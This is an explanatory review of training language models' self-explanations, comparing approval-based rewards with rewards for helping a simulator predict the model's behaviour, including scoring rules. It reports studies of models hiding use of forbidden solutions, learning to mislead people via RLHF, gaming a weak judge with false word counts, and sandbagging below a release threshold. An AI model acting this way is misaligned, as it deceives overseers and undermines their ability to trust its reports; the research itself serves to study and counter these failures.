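# Training AI models' self-explanations by how well they predict the model's behaviour

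## Self-explanations and the two ways to reward them

A self-explanation is a language model's own statement of why it gave an answer or how it behaves on a kind of request. For example, a chatbot may say that eagles can fly and, when asked why, explain that all birds can fly. Users read such explanations to decide how far to trust the answer, and developers read them for signs that a model relies on something it should not. Part of their appeal is that they are in ordinary language. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that this format gives a strong impression of transparency, which makes self-explanations attractive in settings such as hospitals, where few people could use a model's internal numbers.

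A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. The model writes both by the same process, one piece of text after another, and nothing in that process forces the explanation to match what produced the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model has no access to the workings behind its own output, so real introspection is unlikely. But Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that a model's own explanations helped others predict its behaviour better than explanations from stronger outside models did, and they take this as a sign of some self-knowledge. Developers can try to improve explanations by training, usually by rewarding those that people or other models approve of. A newer proposal is to reward explanations that let a reader predict what the same model would answer if the question were different.

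### Before the answer, after it, or without one

Researchers use the word "explanation" for text that a model writes either before or after its answer. Chain-of-thought reasoning comes before the answer and can shape it, although it does not always do so. In an example from Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), a model asked whether eagles can fly writes "eagles are birds, all birds can fly" and then "yes". A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, so it cannot have caused the answer, though it may still describe what did. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues found that chain-of-thought reasoning was not a substantially better guide to a model's other answers than post-hoc explanations, although they had expected it to be.

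A model can also state a general rule about its behaviour, rather than explain one particular answer. For example, when asked how it handles questions about flying animals, it might reply that it says yes for anything with feathers. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) studies such rules. In one case, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small openly available model, how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. It replied that it would not respond to requests that invoke stereotypes, but then complied with a request to argue for ignoring non-western thinkers.

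A rule explicitly covers many requests. A reason given for a single answer, such as "All birds can fly", also covers many requests, but only by implication, which the reader has to work out.

### How approval becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model produce outputs, gives each one a number called the reward, and adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more probable and those with low rewards less so. The adjustment works the same way wherever the reward comes from, so the choice of source matters a great deal. For a sum or a piece of code, a program can often check the output and supply the reward. There is no comparable check for an explanation such as "because all birds can fly", so developers use a judge.

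In the training method that became widely known through ChatGPT, people judge the model's answers. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three steps: train a model that can follow a user's question, collect human preferences and train a second model, called a reward model, on them, then sample outputs from the first model and optimise it against the reward model's ratings. Usually, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), annotators see two answers to the same query and pick the one they prefer. From many such choices, the reward model learns to give numerical scores to answers that no annotator has seen.

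More recently, developers have used another language model as the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) covers setups in which a model scores an output against a written rubric and the score serves as the reward. In its experiments, changing the judge altered the trained model even when the rubric stayed the same.

Whoever the judge is, this is an approval reward, which an explanation earns because the judge likes or accepts it. A hasty judge may find the eagle explanation short and sensible and score it well, while a careful one remembers penguins and marks it down. Both have assessed a sentence about birds without finding out how the model answers questions about them.

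### Plausibility, faithfulness and simulatability

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to its reader, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what determined the model's output. Later work keeps returning to this distinction. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers conflated the two, and gave the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that someone will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because it can have legal consequences.

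Faithfulness is hard to measure directly because researchers usually do not know the true causes of a large model's behaviour, so they cannot check an explanation against them. Instead, they test what should follow if the explanation is faithful. Mayne and colleagues work from the principle that reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at predicting what the model does with similar questions. They give the example of a model that assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients' records differ only in age, and the model gives different answers, so age evidently mattered. If the explanation omits age, it leaves out something a reader needs to predict what the model will do with the next patient.

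A counterfactual input is an altered version of the original input, such as "Can penguins fly?" in place of "Can eagles fly?", on which researchers also run the model. The simulator is the human or model that uses the explanation to predict the model's answer to the counterfactual input. Simulatability is the degree to which a simulator can predict the model's outputs. For example, if the model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a simulator will predict that the model will say penguins can fly too. That prediction is correct if the model does say so, even though penguins can't fly.

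Simulatability and faithfulness are related but different properties. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model's raw weights, the numbers that define it, which are a perfectly faithful account of the model but no use to a human reader. Correct predictions also don't establish how a model reached its answers. One model might say that penguins fly because it applies a rule about birds, while another might hold a separate mistaken belief about each flightless species. If their answers match, the explanation "all birds can fly" scores equally well for both. Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This is false for computer programs in general, since two programs can sort a list by different methods and produce the same result.

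*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoids the difficulty by defining an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, rather than an account of the model's internal computation. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, repeatedly misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code returns. A second model, acting as investigator, generated the hypothesis that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error. Changing the names to "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. This is good evidence about what Gemma does when the names change, whatever the internal mechanism is.

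### The procedure

A prediction reward turns the test into a payment. In outline:

1. Ask the model a question and collect its answer and its explanation. (Can eagles fly? Yes, because all birds can fly.)
2. Alter the question. (Can penguins fly?)
3. Show a simulator the original question, the answer, the explanation and the altered question, and have it forecast what the model will say. (It forecasts yes.)
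4. Put the altered question to the model itself, without the explanation in view.
5. Pay the explanation according to how accurate the forecast was.

If the model says that penguins can fly, the simulator's forecast was right and the explanation is rewarded, even though it is wrong about birds. If the model says that they cannot, the explanation has misled the simulator and gets no reward, even though the model was right about both eagles and penguins. An explanation that mentioned the eagle's large wings and low weight would have been better, because a reader could have worked out the penguin answer from it. Over many rounds, training leads the model to give more explanations of the kind that are rewarded.

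Some of the simulator's success may not come from the explanation. A simulator with the information that chatbots generally answer questions about penguins correctly would forecast "no" without any explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore have the simulator forecast twice, once without the explanation (the baseline forecast) and once with it, and credit the explanation only with the difference. In the penguin case, "all birds can fly" changes the forecast from "no" to "yes", and whether that counts as help or harm depends on the model's actual answer. Scoring formulas differ between papers, but most build on this comparison.

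The fourth step is complicated because the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn against treating a single run as definitive evidence. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses per prompt in their main pipeline and measured how much the rate of a behaviour changed. This takes more compute, but it makes it less likely that a random change in the penguin answer will be mistaken for a fact about the model.

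A person is the natural choice of simulator if the aim is to inform people. But training requires a very large number of forecasts, so in practice the simulator is nearly always another model.

### From a test of explanations to a training reward

The idea is older than chatbots. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) traces the definition back to work from 2016 and credits the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, with formalising it. Later researchers built on a proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They objected that the field judged explanations mostly by a sense of knowing a good one on sight, and they suggested running experiments with people instead. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation,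 the person also sees the output and must say what change would make the model give a different one. In the eagle example, the person would have to find an animal for which the model says no.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed the counterfactual task. In their version, the experimenter alters the input and the person predicts the result, which is easier to run at scale. The five steps above use this version. They collected over 2,100 predictions from 32 trained undergraduates about two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted the models' outputs first without explanations and then with them. They knew that the models were wrong on half of the examples, so they could not succeed by always giving the true answer.

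The explanations in that study came from separate algorithms rather than from the models, and most had no clear effect on how accurately people predicted the models' behaviour. One method, which lists the features that weighed most in a decision, raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points. Another, which shows the most similar known case, raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9 to 10 points. The margins of error were wide, so some other methods may have helped a little. Still, the study was an early sign that explanations can look informative without helping people predict what a model will do.

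Within the year, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) turned the test into a reward. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, they trained a model that wrote explanations in plain English alongside a second model, the simulator. In one version of the training, the first model's reward rose with the probability the simulator assigned to its actual output. Because the simulator predicted the answer to the original question rather than an altered one, an explanation could succeed by giving the answer away ("eagles can fly because they can fly"). The researchers call this label leakage and subtracted a penalty for it. The gains were small, and with the more stable of the two training methods, only one of four changes in the main score was statistically significant. The reinforcement learning version was unstable.

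Chen and colleagues then used altered questions to test the free-text explanations of large language models, still without using the results for training. By 2026, researchers were again using the reward, now on much larger models. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied it to the reasoning that models write before they answer, and Pres and colleagues applied a version of it to general rules. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use a similar reward that doesn't require a simulator. They insert a phrase into the question and reward the explanation for mentioning the phrase if, and only if, the phrase changed the answer.

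### What the reward does not judge

None of these rewards depends on whether the model had good reasons. In some experiments, Hase and Potts plant a cue in the question, meaning text that may sway the model, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. They reward reasoning that admits the cue's influence when the cue changed the answer and does not claim such influence when it had none. They explicitly take no position on whether the model should defer to the professor, and the model may be just as deferential after training as before.

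Suppose a user calls the model the cleverest assistant around, adds that eagles surely cannot fly, and asks whether they can. The model says no and explains that it went along with the user's opinion. The counterfactual input is the same question without the opinion. The simulator predicts that the model will now say yes, and it does, so the explanation gets the full reward. A model that gives in to every flatterer and always admits it can get a perfect score, and so can a model that never gives in and states its real reasons. The reward does not distinguish between them, so a developer who wants the second model has to get it by some other means.

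Pres and colleagues give a starker example, a model that refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but an accurate statement of it is an excellent explanation, because anyone who reads it can predict that the model will refuse to help a student writing about the bomb dropped on Hiroshima and will help with a dangerous request that doesn't contain the word.

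## Why approval is a weak guide to an explanation's accuracy

The argument against rewarding approval is that judges reward explanations that convince them, but a convincing explanation need not describe what drove the answer. Training would then make the model better at convincing the judge without making it better at describing itself. If this is right, a developer who rewards approval will end up with explanations that people trust more but that are no more accurate. There is fairly good evidence that plausible text sways judges and that plausibility is a poor sign of accuracy. The evidence on the effects of training is more mixed.

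### What sways a judge

A plausible explanation can change a judge's verdict on the answer it comes with. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang et al., 2026) gave 14 AI judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and varied only the explanation. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average when there was no explanation, and 29.7% when there was an ordinary justification. They also rejected fewer right answers, so the explanations made them more lenient without making them clearly better at telling right from wrong. Vague text in the form of an explanation did not have this effect, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made the judges much harsher, so they seem to have been responding to specific support for the answer. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques worked no better, on average, than a plain justification.

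Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. On a second set of questions, however, Luna was more lenient when it saw explanations, like the other judges.

People respond to explanations too, but less uniformly. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, asked people to rate answers to common-sense questions on a five-point scale, with or without a supporting argument written by GPT-4o. The argument raised ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point and lowered ratings of right answers by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other. The researchers suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people suspect it is uncertain. When language models rated the same answers, an argument raised their ratings of right and wrong answers alike.

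Both experiments measured how people judged answers, not explanations. But when a judge scores the whole response, an explanation that makes a wrong answer look right increases the model's reward.

### Plausibility and correct forecasts

Chen and colleagues, who supplied the eagle example, provided the first evidence that a convincing explanation may be a poor guide to the model's behaviour. In one of their cases, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to give the same answer about pork belly, but when asked, GPT-4 said that pork belly was not hard to find there. A judge who checked the explanation's facts and logic would still approve of it.

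Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether a monkey would outlive a human on average. In the Stanford Human Preference task, the model picks the better of two replies to a post. For each explanation, language models wrote counterfactual inputs, ten for StrategyQA and six for the preference task. Simulators then inferred the answer that the explanation implied for each input. They could use common sense, so "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, but they set aside any input that the explanation did not settle. The simulators were people for StrategyQA and GPT-4 for the preference task, where GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

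The researchers defined two measures:

- **Precision** is the share of the settled questions on which the model actually gives the implied answer. If an explanation settles six questions and the model answers five of them as implied, precision is 5/6, or 83%.
- **Generality** is one minus the average similarity between pairs of settled questions, so an explanation that covers a more varied set scores higher. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork".

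Average precision was between 77% and 84% on StrategyQA and between 85% and 93% on the preference task, with GPT-4 ahead of GPT-3.5 on both. Chen and colleagues collected no baseline forecasts, so we can't tell from these figures how much the explanations contributed. To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, they made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Generality, meaning how widely an explanation applied across questions, was almost unrelated to precision.

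Chen and colleagues then asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were, and compared the ratings with precision across four explanations of each question (from two models, each explaining both before and after answering). The average correlation was 0.012, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.388, which suggests they agreed to some extent on what made an explanation plausible. But plausibility was almost unrelated to whether the explanation predicted the model's behaviour. The researchers concluded that training on human approval may not fix the problem.

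This is good evidence that the relation was weak, but not as good evidence that there was none. Agreement among the raters shows that the plausibility scores were not pure noise. But each explanation's precision depended on only a few questions, and with only four explanations in each comparison, chance could hide a modest relation. The models are also very old. Mayne and colleagues found that newer models' explanations do help simulators, but this doesn't establish whether people can tell which ones help.

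The raters judged facts and logic, and people asked to judge how well an explanation accounts for the model might do better. Hase and Bansal asked almost exactly that in a 2020 study, where people rated whether the explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". They found no sign that people who gave higher ratings made better predictions. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 out of 7 was associated with anything from a 2.9-point fall to a 5.2-point rise in prediction accuracy, which is compatible with no relation or a small useful one. However, *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, a 2020 paper on a system that answers questions about images, found that users rated explanations more highly when they were predicting the system well. Easy cases might explain some of this, since they could raise both the ratings and the accuracy.

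A more recent experiment measured confidence, which is closer to what a user's approval amounts to. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions, before and after reading its explanations. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a detail that sounded relevant. One read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would count police work as dangerous. The sample was small and GPT-4 was already an old model, but a large gain in confidence with a very small gain in accuracy is what we would expect if the explanations mainly persuade.

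### What training on approval does

Rewarding explanations for plausibility could reduce their accuracy, not just fail to improve it. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) looked for cases of this in *Truthful or Fabricated?*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct maths problems with a "math book" that contained the solution, and instructed it not to use the solutions. In a second test, the model chose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence that mentioned someone's occupation, with an instruction not to rely on stereotypes. Two publicly available reward models scored the responses, with access only to the prompt and the response. In the maths test, the larger one favoured correct answers but gave lower scores to responses that admitted using the book, so the model could score highest by using the solution and not mentioning it.

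The researchers tested whether the model was using the solution by replacing it with the solution to an unrelated problem. Even before any optimisation, accuracy was 18.1 points higher with the real solution, but the share of responses that mentioned using it differed by only 1.6 points.

They then sampled 16 responses to each problem and kept the one that the larger reward model scored highest. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, and admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. These changes don't clearly show more cheating and less honesty, because picking the best of 16 responses would raise accuracy for an honest model too, and the advantage from having the solution shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0. The pronoun test is more convincing. Stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the effect of mentioning the occupation grew from 7.6 points to 20.9, while admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

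Training the model on the reward models' preferences had mixed effects. Ferreira and colleagues counted an explanation as unfaithful if the answer depended on the forbidden information and the explanation didn't mention it. In the pronoun test, the share of unfaithful explanations rose from 13.7% to 20.8% with one reward model and fell to 13.2% with the other. On the maths problems it rose with both, by 1 to 7 percentage points depending on how the researchers sampled the answers. So training on approval can teach a model to conceal what it did, but this depends on the reward model and the task. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, calls reward models' tendency to prefer plausible explanations to faithful ones "faithfulness bias", and attributes it to the fact that they receive only the text.

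*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) compared training on approval with training on usefulness. Readers had to decide whether a short text was by a person or an AI, using a list of features to look for. The researchers trained one version of Qwen 3.6 on 18,891 human choices between pairs of explanations. They trained another to write explanations that would lead readers to the right decision, using a smaller model fitted to 21,263 real decisions to predict what readers would decide.

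| What readers saw | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only | 50.2% |
| Explanations from the untrained model | 51.2% |
| Explanations trained on human preferences | 54.0% |
| Explanations trained on human decisions | 63.8% |

People preferred the explanations trained on preferences to untrained ones from other models 62.2% of the time, but these explanations helped readers much less than the ones trained on decisions. One reason may be that people's preferences barely favoured the correct explanation. When an AI had written the text and the two explanations pointed in opposite directions, people chose the one that pointed towards AI only 50.8% of the time. They more consistently preferred the longer explanation when the difference exceeded 50 words. Readers in this experiment were judging texts, not predicting the model's own outputs, so it shows that approval can differ from usefulness,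 and only by analogy that approval can differ from accuracy about the model.

An earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), found the same pattern for answers. Training on a reward meant to track human approval raised that approval by 6 to 14 points but barely changed how often the answers were correct. People also accepted more wrong answers than before. When the same procedure used a more accurate reward, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often, which is evidence that optimisation itself was not to blame.

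### What judges notice and forecasts miss

Approval does measure some things that the prediction reward can miss. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a medicine, the chatbot advises against it, and its explanation is "I advise against any medicine when the question mentions alcohol". This might predict the chatbot's answers perfectly and earn a full prediction reward. But it doesn't tell the patient what alcohol does when combined with the medicine, which the patient needs to know, and a human judge would probably notice the omission. A judge can also mark down an explanation for being unclear or for spending three paragraphs on something irrelevant, while a language model simulator may predict the chatbot's answers just as well from a badly written explanation.

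Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that explanations should help people to act, and that an accurate one may still be too technical for this. They want explanations to be faithful as well as useful, since it is unsafe to act on an unfaithful one. They also recommend choosing judges for their expertise, because a doctor may spot an invented claim in a diagnosis that a patient finds convincing. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, a 2022 paper, argues more generally that explanations have several independent qualities, including plausibility and faithfulness, and that one score cannot capture both. This is also a problem for training that rewards only prediction.

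For some uses of an explanation, it doesn't matter what drove the answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, a 2026 position paper, accepts that a fluent rationale can help summarise a pattern or suggest a hypothesis, but objects to treating it as evidence of what produced a decision.

In some settings, people also give higher ratings to more useful explanations. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, a 2026 study of people finding their way through maps, found that explanations rated as more helpful also led to shorter paths. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, reports that methods which improved faithfulness also produced explanations that human evaluators generally found less repetitive and more helpful. But directions are relatively easy to rate, because people can imagine following them.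 They have no similar way to judge whether the claim "all birds can fly" led a model to its answer.

### Giving the judge something to check

A developer can give the judge the information it lacks. Ferreira and colleagues did this by running the model a second time with the forbidden information removed. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response before the reward model scored it: "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The reward model could then penalise the model for using the solutions, whether or not its explanation mentioned them.

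In the pronoun test with the larger reward model, this method reduced the share of unfaithful explanations after training from 20.8% to 10.7%, which is lower than before any training. On the maths problems, it made no improvement with that reward model (28.3% against 27.2%). A stricter version, which added the sentence only when the model was right with the solution and wrong without it, reduced the share to 23.6%, but it requires the developer to know the right answer.

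The penalty applied to both honest and dishonest responses, so some of the improvement probably came from the model relying less on the forbidden information rather than admitting to it more often. The method also depends on knowing in advance what to remove. Ferreira and colleagues planted the solutions themselves, but a developer investigating an ordinary answer would have to guess what might have influenced it. A judge given this evidence also no longer relies on plausibility alone, because the evidence comes from running the model on a counterfactual input, as it does for a prediction reward.

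### Paying for honesty alone

OpenAI's "confessions" training, from December 2025, still uses a judge model, but the judge scores only the honesty of a report that the trained model writes about its own answer. The model writes this report in response to a second instruction, after it has answered the original request. It lists the objectives that a good answer should have met, states whether its answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or conflicts.

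The main answer and the confession are rewarded separately, so a model that cheats on a task and admits it keeps any reward it received for cheating and also gets the reward for honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. Separating the rewards removes the incentive to hide cheating that Ferreira and colleagues found when an admission lowered the reward for the whole response.

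The model might still learn to fool the judge of its confessions. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easier way to get the reward, even if this judge is no harder to fool than the main task's grader. If a false confession gets past the judge half the time, an honest one earns more on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That should often be the case, because it is easier to verify one fault that the model points out than to search an entire answer for faults. On the main task, by contrast, a model with a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests gets more reward on average by tricking them.

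The researchers tested this argument with a deliberately weak judge, which scored both the answers and the confessions. The tasks required an exact number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to exploit this by writing the required number after a sentence, such as "(12)", whatever its true length. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting answers that broke the rules, yet the confessions became more accurate, until almost all were correct. In one example, the model labelled the sentences of a letter with false word counts, then wrote in its confession that it had not met the required counts.

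After training, the model was much more likely to say it had failed an objective when it had misbehaved, even on tests unlike the training tasks. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because its reports were already mostly right. These are OpenAI's own results, but they are a success for a reward based on a judge's assessment, and the judge did not need to know the correct answers.

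The results are weaker for questions about why the model did something. One test covered sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, under a rule that a score above 50% would prevent the model's release. Confessions on this test seemed to get worse with training. In most of the failures the researchers inspected, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but left out the most important part of a self-explanation, that it was trying to stay below the threshold. In Barak and colleagues' tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitoring model often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though they say confessions were not designed for this. A judge can check a word count by reading the answer, but checking whether a hint changed the answer requires running the model again without the hint.

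## Turning an explanation into a forecast that can be scored

Running the model again without the hint shows whether its answer changes. To reward good explanations, a developer needs a rule that turns this result into a score. Suppose a question includes a remark that a professor favours answer B, the model answers B, and without the remark it gives a different answer in 80% of runs. A good explanation would lead the simulator to put the probability of a change at about 80%. The simplest rule gives 1 if the simulator correctly predicted whether the answer would change and 0 if it did not. This rule scores the good explanation no higher than one that leads to a probability of 99%, because the simulator predicts a change in both cases. Weather forecasters had a similar problem, and the solution was to score the probability instead of the prediction.

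### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecast probability against what happened. Brier proposed one in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) while working at the US Weather Bureau. He was concerned about hedging, where forecasters predict something other than what they expect because it will score better. He remarked that working out how a forecast will score is often easier than working out the weather.

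Brier's score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, counting 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Brier's example was a set of ten real forecasts, in which it rained three times and the average score was 0.19. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time, which matches how often it rained, would have scored 0.42, only slightly better than the 0.44 for forecasting 20% every time. The real forecasts scored much better because they gave higher probabilities of rain when it was more likely.

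For a yes-or-no event, we can halve Brier's score and subtract it from 1, so that higher is better:

quadratic score = 1 − (outcome − forecast)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Researchers developed the theory of such scores during the 1970s for use in meteorology, economics and psychology, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). The standard definitions are in a review by Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Suppose an event has probability q and the forecast is r. The average score is then

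q × (score of r if the event happens) + (1 − q) × (score of r if it does not)

A scoring rule is proper if, whatever q is, no forecast has a higher average score than r = q. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower one. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who wants the highest score should therefore report exactly what they believe. (This assumes that the forecast does not affect the event, an assumption relaxed by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.)

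The proof for the quadratic score takes two lines. The average squared error of a forecast r is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q − 2qr + r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

so the average score is

1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

The forecast appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = q and lowers the score otherwise. The quadratic score is therefore strictly proper.

The other common choice is the logarithmic score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace back to at least 1952. It is the logarithm of the forecast probability of the actual outcome, so log r if the event happens and log(1 − r) if it doesn't. The average, q log r + (1 − q) log(1 − r), has its only maximum at r = q, so this score is strictly proper too. With base-2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits.

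In the hint example, the event is that the answer changes when the hint is removed, and its probability is 0.8. These are the average scores of four forecasts:

| Forecast | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score (bits) | Right-or-wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −1.00 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | −0.72 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | −0.79 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | −1.34 | 0.8 |

Both strictly proper scores are highest for the accurate forecast, but the logarithmic score penalises overconfidence more heavily. A forecast of 0.99 does better than 0.5 under the quadratic score but worse under the logarithmic score, because the answer stays the same in one run out of five and the forecast gave that only a 1% chance. A forecast of exactly 1 would eventually score minus infinity, so a developer who uses the logarithmic score has to keep forecasts away from 0 and 1.

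The right-or-wrong score treats any forecast above 0.5 as a prediction that the answer will change, and gives half a point for a forecast of exactly 0.5. Gneiting and Raftery classify it as proper but not strictly proper. If the true chance of a change is 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 earns as much on average as any other, but so do forecasts of 0.9 and 0.99. Training on this score therefore cannot teach calibrated confidence, meaning confidence that matches how often the event happens.

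The difference is clearer on a graph of the average score that an accurate forecast earns at each true probability q. For the quadratic score, the graph is a curve that falls from 1 at q = 0 to 0.75 at q = 0.5, then rises back to 1 at q = 1. The straight line that touches the curve at 0.9 shows the average score of a forecast of 0.9 for every q. Because the curve bends upwards everywhere, the line lies below it except at 0.9, so a forecast of 0.9 is the best one only if the true probability is 0.9. For the right-or-wrong score, the graph is a V made of two straight lines. All forecasts above 0.5 share the same line, so they all earn the same. The statistician Leonard Savage connected proper scores to convex curves in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of his result.

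Right-or-wrong scoring gets worse if the simulator chooses its prediction at random in line with its confidence, predicting a change in 90% of runs when its forecast is 0.9. If the true probability of a change is 0.8, a forecast of r earns an average score of 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r), which is 0.68 for a forecast of 0.8 and 0.79 for a forecast of 0.99. This equals the average probability that the simulator gave to the actual answer. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and point out that it is not proper, despite its intuitive appeal. It would push explanations towards sounding certain. Averaging right-or-wrong scores over several simulators can have a similar effect, because the average rises each time the explanation persuades another simulator to predict the more likely answer.

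### From prose to a number

An explanation such as "I relied on the professor's remark" does not contain a probability, so no scoring rule applies to it directly. The developer has to score the simulator's forecast instead, so the explaining model's reward depends on a probability that the simulator chose.

A strictly proper score therefore encourages explanations that lead to accurate forecasts, but it can't ensure that the explanations are true. If the simulator can end up at any forecast, the model gets the highest expected score from any text that leads the simulator to 0.8. "The professor's remark usually decides my answer to questions like this" might do that. So might "I worked through the options, leaned towards A, and let the professor's remark tip me to B", even if the model worked through nothing. Both would then score 0.84 on average.

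The score doesn't guarantee honest wording either, because simulators misread explanations. Suppose the accurate statement "the hint probably decided my answer" leads the simulator to forecast a probability of only 0.6, while "the hint entirely decided my answer" leads it to forecast 0.95. The accurate statement scores 0.80 on average and the exaggeration 0.82, so training would favour the exaggeration, which would mislead a person who takes the words literally. Training the simulator on the model's past explanations and answers would probably help, since it would learn what this model means by "probably". But it would then rely on experience that a new human reader lacks.

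A model can avoid these problems by stating a probability itself, such as "there is an 80% chance that my answer would change without the hint". The claim is then itself the forecast, so a strictly proper score favours an accurate claim. Pres and colleagues use this approach in an experiment with simulated coins, where the model states each coin's probability of heads. But such a statement covers very little. A reader can't learn from it what the model would do if the hint came from a friend instead of a professor, whereas an explanation in words might cover that case.

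Karvonen and colleagues also train models to predict their own behaviour without using a simulator, but their models answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether an edit would make a difference. A reader who sees only that word can't tell whether the model is 60% or 99% sure, even though the usual training method for language models applies a strictly proper score, the logarithmic score, to the model's probability of writing "yes". As Oesterheld and colleagues note, the standard training loss is that score with its sign reversed.

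### The gain over the baseline

An explanation should earn credit only for what it adds to the baseline forecast. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, the simulator makes that forecast from the original question, the model's answer and the altered question. Mayne and colleagues define two measures of the improvement:

gain = accuracy with − accuracy without

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

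The normalised gain is the improvement in forecast accuracy from the explanations, as a share of the largest improvement possible. It is 1 if the explanations make every forecast correct, 0 if they leave accuracy unchanged and negative if they reduce it. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose by 9.55 percentage points, from 72.50% to 82.05%, out of a possible 27.5 points, so the normalised gain was 34.7%. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, had a larger gain of 10.02 points but a smaller normalised gain of 32.8%, because the simulators predicted it less accurately without the explanations.

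Hase and Potts make the same comparison for single explanations. They call an explanation "actively helpful" if the simulator is right with it and wrong without it, and "actively harmful" if the reverse is true.

Subtracting the baseline score does not change which explanation earns the most, because the baseline forecast does not depend on the explanation. The subtraction matters more when training can also change the model's answers, because the model might become easier to predict without explaining itself any better. The baseline forecast would then improve as well.

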